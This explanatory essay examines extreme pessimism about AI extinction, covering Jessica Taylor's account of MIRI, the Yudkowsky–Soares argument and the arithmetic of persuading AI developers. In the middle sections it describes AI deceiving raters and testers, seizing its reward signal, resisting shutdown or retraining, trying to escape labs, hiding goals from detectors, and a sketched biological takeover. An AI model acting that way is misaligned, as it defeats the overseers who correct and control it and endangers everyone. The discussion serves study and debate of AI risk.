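# Extreme pessimism about AI extinction and how it affects decisions

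## What the pessimists believe and where the view took shape

Extreme pessimism about artificial intelligence (AI) combines four beliefs: that machines able to match people at most intellectual work will arrive soon, that they will probably cause human extinction, that many groups would build them anyway, and that nobody can talk those groups out of it in time. Jessica Taylor encountered this view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where she was a researcher from 2015 to 2017. *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), her essay about that time, takes its title from the term for true information that may do harm if it spreads. By her account, MIRI's leaders believed that many people would soon be bringing about the end of the world, that reasoning with them would not stop it, and that everyone would probably die within 20 years. She wrote that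 they also considered it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would torture people.

Taylor wrote four years after the events, partly to explain a breakdown she had suffered soon after leaving. Nate Soares, her boss at MIRI, disputed much of her account. In a comment on the page *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* (2021), he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and another commenter thought any paraphrase of hers would probably miss the speaker's meaning. Her summary is therefore better evidence of how the view sounded to a researcher inside MIRI than of what any one leader believed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, have since made their view on extinction clear in a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

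### Four claims that can come apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive, and people can have short timelines whatever they expect to happen afterwards. One example is Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI as a techno-optimist. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026), Narayanan expected AI to start improving itself recursively within a year and said that it might already be smarter than any individual human. Yet he put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argued that AI has many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market keeps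 any single AI from taking control of the future. He agrees with the pessimists that powerful AI is near and that many actors will build it, but he finds the number of builders reassuring.

People in this debate call such an estimate a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figure means little unless the event and date are specified. Narayanan also gave a 5% chance that silicon substrates will have replaced every human body by 2050, which many people would surely count as doom. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gives human extinction a chance above 10% "within the next decade", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026). Aaron Scher of MIRI cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone if development continues,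 but he gives no date.

Hubinger's field, alignment, is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Calling extinction the default result means that it follows if nobody solves that problem first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the worry with a superintelligent AI that is told to maximise the production of paper clips and converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips and the means of making them. The AI has no malice towards people, but its makers never built human welfare into its goals. Scher's claim in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) is also conditional. He expects superintelligence to go "catastrophically wrong" if humanity builds it with current methods and understanding, which leaves open the possibility of finding better methods or deciding not to build it.

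One can accept all of that and expect AGI in the next century, or expect it soon and think that governments will step in. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is close to the second position. In 2026, right after receiving a Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, in large part because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Timothy Gowers, also a mathematician, reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman readily admits that something like an international treaty to slow development would probably do far more good than mathematics.

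The claim that many actors would build a dangerous AI is about institutions, and it could be false even if the technology is as dangerous as MIRI supposes. Michael Vassar, a friend who discussed these questions with Taylor in 2017, thought that people at every level of institutions commonly play zero-sum games, in which one person's gain is another's loss. By Taylor's account, he concluded that they were unlikely to coordinate well enough to cause harm on the scale MIRI feared.

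Pessimists also believe that the people building AI will not listen, and this belief has a strong and a weak version. Taylor recalled Soares and Yudkowsky telling her that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would not stop dangerous work even if someone gave them good reasons. Soares later explained that he had meant something weaker, that persuasion might be possible but take too long. Arguing with researchers is pointless if the strong version is true, but under the weak version it becomes more worthwhile with every year that AGI does not arrive. The weak version therefore depends heavily on the claim about when AGI will arrive.

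A person can also think that the people building AI won't listen to argument without expecting anyone to die. Mark O'Connell, who spent months among people worried about AI for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017), wrote in The Irish Times in September 2026 that he didn't believe in the apocalypse any more than he had ten years earlier. But he described an industry that lobbies relentlessly against regulation and will accept almost any damage as long as there is money to be made.

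### What "destroy the world" means

The pessimists' usual charge is that people will cause extinction while pursuing profit, prestige or a good they sincerely believe in. Hardly anyone accuses AI organisations of intending it, so Taylor's remark that MIRI's leaders encouraged her to think that many AI organisations "were trying to destroy the world" can mislead if taken literally. There are a few exceptions: Taylor mentions discussions among her friends of "pessimizing", or doing the wrong thing on purpose, and Vassar cited the original mission of the AI company OpenAI as an example of the result.

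Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well and raced anyway because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gives three reasons why companies keep building what they fear: they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, they think nobody can learn to make a dangerous AI safe without first building one, and they assume that a rival will build it if they stop. The third reason also involves profit, since whoever wins the race stands to become enormously rich. A person could act on all three reasons with a clear conscience and no wish to harm anybody.

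Taylor also wrote only of "many people", but some pessimists go on to conclude that most people would destroy the world if they had the means. That is a much stronger claim, and it needs its own evidence about the population at large, or at least about the laboratory leaders, senior researchers, investors and governments who decide whether the most advanced AI gets built and how fast. The available evidence looks mixed. In July 2026, according to Down To Earth, hundreds of employees of AI companies signed a call for a slowdown, which is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone in the field is indifferent. But signing a call is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of concern.

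If one reckless laboratory is enough to kill everyone, it makes little difference to the danger whether the others are reckless too. But believing that most of them are reckless affects how a person regards other people, and so whether asking for their cooperation seems worth the trouble.

### Mistake theory and conflict theory

Whether to argue with AI developers depends on why they disagree. Taylor and her critics took their terms for this from *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who credited the distinction to one of his commenters. Alexander was writing about politics in general. In his account, mistake theorists treat politics as something like medicine. The state is ill, and everyone is a doctor arguing over diagnosis and cure. Debate is essential because somebody is wrong and evidence can show who. Conflict theorists treat politics as war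 between blocs with different interests, and they give debate a minor clarifying role at best. An employee may debate a raise with the boss, but both know that they are on opposite sides and that power will settle most of it. The Alignment Forum's *Conflict vs Mistake* describes the contrast as whether society's problems come from people who are bad at achieving common goals or from adversaries whose goals are incompatible.

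Alexander divided each theory again. Easy mistake theorists think that foolish people make simple errors, while hard mistake theorists think that the questions are complicated and the evidence is still too thin. He suggested, more tentatively, that conflict theory has an easy version with cartoon villains and a hard version in which comprehensible worldviews conflict. All four have counterparts in the dispute over AI. The developers may never have followed the argument for extinction through, or they may have done so, and reasonable people differ about a machine that nobody has yet built. They may be greedy, or they may be willing to accept some risk to everyone for the sake of curing diseases and ending poverty, while their critics are not.

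In 2018 Alexander leaned towards mistake theory, but less confidently than before. In a later essay, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, he called simple versions of conflict theory "clearly wrong", but said this did not make simple versions of mistake theory right. For example, he argues that parents on both sides of the vaccination debate want healthy children, so one side must be making a terrible mistake. He thinks much political belief comes from motivated reasoning, in which people favour the conclusions that make them feel good about themselves, but that strong enough evidence can still persuade them.

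AI extinction only partly resembles the vaccine case. The builders would die along with everyone else, but a laboratory whose gamble succeeds keeps a large share of the gains, while the whole world carries the risk. This is a real conflict of interest even among people who all want to live. Coxon's description of Anthropic fits neither theory well. He says the staff are not mistaken about the danger and do not want anything their rivals would hate, but they and their rivals distrust each other. Better arguments about alignment would not resolve that distrust, though a credible agreement might. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* (2026), Coxon thinks the industry can in theory coordinate but is not on course to do so soon enough.

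Taylor said that MIRI's leaders encouraged her towards "a kind of conflict theory" about other AI organisations. Soares denied that his remarks implied one. Taylor agreed that even a mistake theorist has to ask how long beliefs take to converge, but she stood by her memory that he had called persuasion intractable. She added that a written argument can reach many readers at once.

### MIRI, its neighbours and the year 2017

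MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, researches how to align advanced AI and has more recently warned the public about it. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum for people who want to reason better. Its members often call themselves rationalists, and his essays there, the Sequences, are their common reading. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, taught reasoning techniques at workshops and shared much of MIRI's social circle. Effective altruism is a wider movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and some of them came to rank AI among the world's most pressing problems.

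In an earlier post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor dates the darker mood to early 2017, about a year after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. At an AI conference at Asilomar, in California, she heard another attendee joke about a "short timelines bug" that was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI would come in 5 to 15 years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also shortened their timelines. One person noticed that his timeline only ever got shorter and decided to make the whole adjustment at once, which is sound reasoning only if the trend came from evidence rather than from the influence of the people around him.

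MIRI became secretive at about the same time. Taylor and her colleagues were told not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. Taylor thought AGI was further off. When she considered writing a blog post estimating when it would arrive, people discouraged her, arguing that open discussion among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. Someone told her that to doubt the short timelines she must think herself better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky, though she concedes that he would have rejected this argument. The secrecy and the pressure not to disagree made it hard to find out whether the forecast of short timelines was wrong.

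The neighbouring communities did not share one forecast either. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, was far less pessimistic, if a critic who argued MIRI's side can be trusted. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the critic recalls that as late as 2020 the funder's thinking centred on a median of 30 years to AGI, and that leaders who disagreed mostly expected a longer wait. The critic treats a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk at about 5%, as typical of the funder's view of the danger. Views on LessWrong also varied. One commenter on *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* agreed with Taylor that MIRI had lost something important around 2017, but held timelines much shorter than hers, though on the long side by MIRI's standards.

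For years only a small circle argued about this. The audience was much wider by 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind declared, as Down To Earth recalls, that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the general press began to cover the subject more intensely. Coxon wrote in a resignation thread that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and the thread drew tens of millions of views. O'Connell, who remembered a "small but vocal group" from a decade before, now called their ideas "no longer remotely fringe" and quoted headlines about human extinction from the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. He suspected that the talk also helped the industry attract investment, since a product able to end humanity must be worth a great deal to whoever controls it.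 In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball similarly presented extinction as a story that the AI industry had imposed on the public.

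## The case that advanced AI will probably kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares have made the best-known argument that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. His book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), argues the same for general readers, and MIRI's statement *The Problem* (2025) does so at essay length. The book's title omits an important condition in the full thesis, which is that the superintelligence is built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in the LessWrong review *Book Review*).

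Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of his essay, he says he would accept an AGI that carried out one enormous useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He also thinks alignment is possible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he thinks nobody is on course to write that textbook in time.

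Suppose a company wants an assistant that helps people, so it trains a chatbot by asking people to rate its answers and reinforcing the ones they like. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, and MIRI regards it as the most important alignment technique in use. The company then trains more and more capable successors in the same way, until one far surpasses its makers.

### Intelligence does not bring kindness

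Yudkowsky and Soares invoke the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. This is their reply to the many people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to realise that killing everyone is wrong, or at least pointless. In their argument, a goal need not involve any feeling and is simply an outcome that a system keeps steering towards despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish keeps steering towards checkmate.

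*Orthogonality*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains the idea with tiny titanium cubes. A person who had to sell cubes to feed a family could work out how to make a great many of them, and would keep going despite finding cubes boring. Another mind could act on the same calculations directly, without needing money or a family as a reason. Even if that mind learned to predict moral judgements well enough to get top marks on an ethics exam, it would still choose whichever action made the most cubes.

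This argument is theoretical, and its conclusion is modest. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* claims only that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paper clips and AIs that are nice. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who disagrees with Yudkowsky about the danger, accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the thesis's defenders go from this possibility to a far stronger claim, that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated and alignment is therefore extremely unlikely. That inference would be a mistake, and even the book's supplement acknowledges that orthogonality leaves open how hard it is to give an AI one goal rather than another.

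Soares thinks chatbots can already identify the right response but don't always give it. In 2025 the press reported cases of chatbots apparently driving users into psychosis. On *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that when the models are asked whether to tell a user with such symptoms to get some sleep or that he is the chosen one, they all pick sleep, yet in real conversations they have done otherwise. The host, Spencer Greenberg, observed that chatbots are helpful in the vast majority of conversations, which suggests that they usually do give the response they would identify as right. Still, a chatbot that can describe a helpful answer will keep giving helpful answers only if training has made it do so.

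### Training selects behaviour

Soares describes modern AIs as "grown rather than crafted". Engineers write the procedure that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score better, but they do not write the resulting network, so they cannot remove a behaviour by deleting the line of code that causes it. The score depends only on what the network does, so any internal goal that leads to high-scoring behaviour will survive training, whether or not the engineers intended it.

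At least two goals would earn the company's chatbot good ratings. It might pursue the user's welfare, or it might pursue approval. If none of the raters is prone to delusions, both goals lead to much the same answers, so the company can't tell from the ratings which one the chatbot has. Soares suspects that real training tends to leave AIs with shallow drives like the second, aimed at proxies for what the developers wanted.

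MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a target that would be safe for a very capable AI to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting the AI to adopt that target at all. Stories about genies who grant wishes too literally illustrate the outer problem, but MIRI considers the inner one more fundamental because developers do not yet know how to make an AI pursue the target they choose. Yudkowsky also expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. He argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but cannot correct a goal that merely coincides with the intended one on the training examples, since that goal produces no errors there.

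Both men's main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, and a taste for sweet and fatty food helped our ancestors do this. Their descendants invented junk food and contraception, which let people satisfy evolved desires in ways that don't spread genes. Yudkowsky gives this case great weight because it is the only known one in which an optimising process produced general intelligence, but a single case is limited evidence, and deep learning differs from natural selection. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random, though it thinks both processes find simple, barely adequate solutions first. Engineers can also choose training examples and retrain a model when they notice a fault, whereas natural selection has no foresight.

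Two observations from 2025 are more direct. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, Soares said, OpenAI could only instruct it to stop, and this largely failed. Elon Musk's company tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke", after which Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. Greenberg countered that OpenAI had gained much better control of its models between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares answered that a model which cared about the right things and a model with odd drives would both behave well in training, so good behaviour is no evidence for either and only the odd failures distinguish them.

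That answer accounts for ordinary helpfulness better than it accounts for the decline in failures. If failures are evidence of a hidden drive, then a decline in failures should be evidence against one, unless developers have only learned to suppress the symptoms. Soares thinks they may have, and conversations alone cannot show whether he is right.

### Most goals put an AI in conflict with people

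Suppose the company's most advanced model does pursue approval. If it can also carry out projects that last for months, it must be good at foreseeing obstacles and getting around them, and MIRI argues that long-term problem-solving is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. People can be obstacles. They might switch the AI off, and then it would get no more approval, or they might retrain it to pursue something else, which is nearly as bad by the standard of its present goal. It would have reason to resist both even without an instinct for self-preservation. Money, energy and computing power would also help it whatever its goal was. This pattern, in which very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, is called instrumental convergence.

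An AI that accepted correction even so would be what researchers call corrigible. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. He compares the task to teaching a system arithmetic with one exception, that 222 plus 222 makes 555. Training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but he expects the exception to break on new ones.

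An AI that pursues approval need not go on pleasing anybody. Yudkowsky points out that it could deceive the people who give the ratings, or replace them with some other source of the same signal. It would then want to make sure that nobody could take the signal away again. MIRI gives three reasons why people would die at that point:

- Their bodies, food, air and sunlight consist of matter and energy that the AI could use.
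- They might build a second superintelligence with different goals, which makes them potential rivals.
- Self-replicating industry might give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if the AI did not regard people as a threat.

MIRI compares this indifference to the way builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site.

To explain how an AI could win such a conflict, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of scientific thinking each week. MIRI admits that faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster, but expects an AI to plan carefully and to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which are quick to test. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuades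 or bribes someone to mix the proteins. These form a tiny factory that builds further machines, which spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at once. He presents this as the minimum a superintelligence could do, and assumes it would find a better method.

Some people think the AI might spare humanity for its own reasons, such as the gains from trade. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage holds that even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, and points out that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars. The book's supplement also argues against relying on a bargain made while people could still switch the AI off. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an AI probably would not value keeping its word for its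 own sake. Even a slight fondness for people would be enough to save them, but according to *But why would the AI kill us?*, instilling one that lasts is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

The support for this step is mostly theoretical. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical review, describes dangerous power-seeking as likely "under certain assumptions", and much of the dispute is over those assumptions. Soares mentioned AIs that had tried to escape from the lab in certain tests, but said in October 2025 that this was maybe worrying and maybe not, and that the AIs were not close to succeeding. The tests are evidence that training had not removed the behaviour. But the AIs did this only under particular conditions, so we can't tell much from the tests about how many goals would lead an AI to try to escape under other conditions.

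### Methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones

The company will test its models before relying on them, but it can do so safely only while they are too weak to do serious harm. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to overpower people would have options it never had during training, and that some problems will not appear until then. If the company's chatbot cannot seize control of its own ratings, its best way to win approval is to be helpful. A chatbot that cared about users would also be helpful, so both would pass the same tests. The difference would appear only when one of them had a real chance of taking control. MIRI compares such testing to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching him play a board game when he knows he has an audience.

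Looking inside the model would help if researchers could read its goals there. MIRI acknowledges real progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but quotes specialists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who say the field is still far from understanding these networks. Yudkowsky adds that even a good detector of dangerous thoughts might not help for long, because training a model until the detector finds none will partly make its thoughts safer and partly make the dangerous ones harder to detect.

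Some experimental evidence suggests that models can mislead their testers. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which a model trained with secret instructions hid them during evaluation and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie so that the company would release it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview later that year. MIRI warns against taking comfort from the incompetence, since the first models to attempt something are usually bad at it. However, Anthropic had given its model the secret instructions, so the paper shows that a hidden aim can survive testing but not how often one arises by accident. In the psychosis cases of 2025, which involved no planted aim, a model's answers to direct questions were a poor guide to what it did in conversation.

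A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that situations where mistakes kill everyone differ from those where they don't, but replies that the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Feedback training supports the commenter's view, since by 2025 developers had used it on several generations of increasingly capable chatbots and the results, as Greenberg said, had mostly improved. But all of those chatbots were on the safe side of Yudkowsky's line, where mistakes don't kill everyone. Showing that the methods will stop working at the line, or that they will keep working past it, requires a theory of which changes matter, and MIRI says that no such theory exists.

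### The first serious failure allows no second try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on what he calls the first critical try. People solve very hard problems when they can learn from repeated failure, and he believes they would solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited attempts. His example is the sigmoid, a complicated function that most neural networks used for decades even though it transmits training signals poorly through many layers. Taking the larger of a number and zero works far better, but researchers needed decades to discover this and show that it worked. He expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence to rely on similarly flawed methods.

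Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the landing of a spacecraft on Mars to explain the problem. Engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have been lost because they had not anticipated everything it would encounter. The engineers at least had precise methods for steering to an unfamiliar place. Yudkowsky doubts that AI developers take even as much care as engineers take with an ordinary bridge.

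The flattering ChatGPT of 2025 can serve as evidence for either side. OpenAI's first fix largely failed, as one would expect if first attempts to correct an AI are unreliable. But like other chatbot failures, this one killed nobody outright and left the company free to try something else. A company could not retrain a successor that had taken control of the computers and of everyone with the authority to shut them down.

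How much warning we would get depends on how suddenly AIs become dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks fast gains are likely and would expose many alignment problems at about the same time. If progress is slower, researchers might spend years working with AIs of roughly human ability before any AI could take over. Commenters argued about this when MIRI reposted *The Problem* on LessWrong in August 2025. One doubted that researchers would use those years to make the necessary breakthroughs, and asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion. It would change the odds at least somewhat, since researchers could learn from failures while the failures were still survivable. But someone would still have to decide when the first AI able to take over was safe to run, and they would again get no second try if they were wrong.

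### Why some say 90% and others 10%

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon intervene aggressively. Many people who share their worries give lower figures. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, although in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was between 10% and 90%.

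Much of the gap comes from which outcome each side treats as the default. Someone who gives a low figure may think extinction happens only if several premises are all true. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, for example, each premise has a substantial probability, so the conclusion has a "non-negligible" one. Five premises, each with a 65% chance of being true given the ones before it, would put the chance of extinction at about 12%.

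Yudkowsky and Soares ask what survival would require. Developers would have to give a superintelligence goals that leave room for people, although they cannot yet reliably give an AI any particular goal. Those goals would have to hold up in situations unlike anything in training. Developers would also have to pick out a sound method from many unsound ones, whose inventors have strong reasons to oversell them. They would have to do all this on the first critical attempt, and somebody would have to stop less careful groups from building an unaligned AI soon afterwards. If each of these five conditions had a 50% chance of being met, given that the others were met, humanity would have about a 3% chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares would call a 50% chance for each generous. Critics reject multiplying the odds this way, but the calculation shows how someone can be unsure about each step and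 still be nearly certain of extinction.

MIRI argues that not knowing which goals a superintelligence will end up with is a reason to expect the worst, because most possible goals would lead to a world in which people cannot live. It compares optimists to someone who thinks he has a 50% chance of winning the lottery because he will either win or lose. MIRI's conclusion depends on treating training as something like a random draw from the possible goals. If developers can steer training even roughly, we can learn little about the odds by counting those goals.

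In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky also suggests that middling estimates of the risk from the technology itself are hard to justify. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to any real chance that anyone survives, and that a group that had managed this could probably bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort.

Other alignment researchers attribute the difference to how Yudkowsky thinks about the future. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a discussion that followed a series of debates with him, one participant said that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all possible futures, so when someone describes a future in which people survive, he notices which regularity it violates and judges it improbable. The other person, in this account, thinks the story is unlikely only because any detailed story is. Rohin Shah, one of his opponents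 in the debates, said that he considered a range of possible futures and could not see why anyone should focus on one main prediction about something so uncertain. Another participant replied that a hopeful person should be able to describe at least one good future in detail, to show that its parts fit together, and that almost nobody visibly tries.

This is a reasonable demand, but meeting it would prove only that survival is possible, which Yudkowsky already accepts. The 90% figure depends on whether his regularities are real. If they are, the same facts about training and goals would cause most plans for survival to fail together, so having many plans would offer little protection. Someone who thinks the regularities are only fairly likely to be real should give a much lower figure, even if they accept several of the steps.

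### A conditional claim

A person who sees a 95% chance of extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, but an 80% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building one, would put the overall risk at 19%. MIRI's own figure is the chance of extinction if governments do not act, so it includes both the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and the chance that extinction follows.

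In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that an agreement among the largest developers not to build AGI would only buy time, because computer chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. He therefore assumed that survival required a pivotal act, a single drastic action that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI afterwards, and that people would need an aligned AGI to carry it out. To show how powerful the act would have to be, he gave the example of destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, but added that he did not advocate this.

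By 2025 MIRI was arguing that an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence could avert the catastrophe. It expected the ban to be long, because solving alignment might take several generations of researchers, whereas MIRI would have been moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human was still two decades away. As a first step it proposed an "off switch", under which governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance how to shut it down. MIRI hoped that governments that rejected a full ban might still want an off switch for smaller emergencies, such as a flood of false information from bots during an epidemic.

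## The case that the people building AI cannot be talked out of it

If the people building AI came to believe that it would kill everyone, they could stop without a treaty. Pessimists doubt that persuasion will be enough, for three reasons. Developers who accept the argument may have too much to lose by acting on it. Persuading them may take longer than building AGI. And even if most developers agree to stop, a single group that continues may be enough to kill everyone. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. For example, paying researchers to keep dangerous results secret would make it easier for them to act on their fears, but it wouldn't stop an intelligence agency that had stolen the code.

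### Why researchers might agree and carry on

Yudkowsky explained the incentive problem in a September 2021 online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up for private gain. Keeping a discovery inside a laboratory uses up very little of it. Announcing the result uses up more, because rivals learn that it is possible. Publishing the method uses up more still, releasing the code even more, and releasing the trained model the most. Each step also earns the researcher more prestige and a better salary. A researcher who fully accepts the danger, and so publishes nothing, can expect less worried colleagues to get promoted instead.

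Yudkowsky called it futile to wish for everybody to act against their incentives, but he thought a laboratory could change those incentives. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep a discovery secret and still get credit for it inside the company. This would work only if some researchers were worried enough to take the option, so persuasion would still matter.

The leaders who would have to change the rules have their own incentives. In a comment on *Occupational Infohazards*, Soares said it was understandable for a laboratory to think that it couldn't attract the best researchers if it imposed secrecy from the start. Taylor recalled him saying that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had said he couldn't stop his researchers from publishing dangerous work even if he tried. Even if this third-hand account is wrong, an organisation can carry on with something its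 leader privately regrets, because staff would leave or the parent company would object if it stopped.

Incentives explain careless publishing better than they explain building a machine that one expects to be fatal. A promotion is worth little to someone who expects to be dead in five years, but it can still tempt a researcher who thinks the risk is small or that one more paper will hardly change the date of the catastrophe. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that many people were keen to build AGI because they thought it would be "super neat" or very profitable, and did not expect it to destroy the world. If he was right, many of them had not yet accepted the argument that AI would cause extinction, and nobody could know how they would behave once they did.

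### Persuasion on a deadline

Soares's case is mostly about time. He said he approved of talking to the leaders of AI laboratories, had done it himself and expected to do it again, but he did not expect any leading laboratory to slow down or stop soon enough. Two people who disagree deeply about AI need many hours to work out why, and he predicted that nobody would put in those hours in the cases that mattered. He advised people to practise on friends before using up laboratory leaders' limited attention.

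He expected developers to respond much better to a solution to the alignment problem than to a request that they stop. A laboratory would sacrifice far less by adopting a safe method than by giving up AGI. He therefore preferred to solve alignment first and persuade people afterwards. The drawback is that the persuading can't begin until somebody has solved the problem that MIRI considers the hardest.

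Taylor replied that many people can read the same written argument. Suppose that a hundred key researchers would each need fifty hours of conversation. One person could do this in 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and ten people could do it in three months. So even on MIRI's short timelines, the persuaders probably had enough time. The harder part was getting a hundred busy people to give up fifty hours each. A book or an essay spares the persuader from repeating the argument, but every reader still has to find the time, and readers get no answer to objections the author didn't foresee.

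Soares's own account contains some evidence that quiet persuasion can achieve something. When OpenAI appeared, he wrote about it on MIRI's blog more warmly than he felt, partly because sensible people were trying to redirect the company from within and he didn't want to spoil their chances. He later judged that they had accomplished something, because OpenAI's new charter was much saner than its original plan to give AGI to everyone, but he found the overall result underwhelming. Taylor objected at the time that the blog post was misleading. Soares now agrees that he should have been fully candid and credits her with seeing the mistake early.

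### One unpersuaded group is enough

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant asked whether Yudkowsky's outlook was grim mainly for technical or social reasons. He said technical, arguing that even if a handful of projects cooperated perfectly, they could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months to two years later. The participant replied that this sounded like a coordination failure by all of humanity. Yudkowsky said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth was never going to do this. The worldwide ban that MIRI was proposing by 2025 would need much of the coordination that he ruled out in 2021.

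He also expected the technology to spread. DeepMind would probably reach AGI first. If nobody stole the code immediately, another group would get there about a year later. If that group was Anthropic, it might also refrain from running the system at full power. Within another couple of years, Facebook's laboratory and hobbyists would have it too, and intelligence agencies would be stealing copies from one another. China and Russia might sensibly decide not to run their stolen copies, while France might pass its copy to three French companies. Fear of this spread could also push the first, careful builders to move too fast.

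Simple arithmetic shows why partial success at persuasion counts for so little on this view. Suppose ten groups could build a dangerous AGI, and each independently has a 20% chance of going ahead recklessly. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 89%. Completely persuading five of the groups lowers that chance only to 67%. Cutting every group's chance to 5% lowers the overall chance to 40%, and getting it below 10% requires cutting each group's chance to about 1%. Preventing most of the groups from acquiring the technology also helps, but with three capable groups left, each still at 20%, the overall chance is 49%.

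The 89% figure holds only if the groups decide independently, but real laboratories influence one another. They read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and can all be frightened by the same accident. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a public event alarming enough to reduce each group's chance of recklessness to 2%, and that without the event each group's chance is 38%. The average for each group is still 20%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 18% with the event and 99% without it, which averages out at 59%. If the groups always made the same choice, that chance would be 20%.

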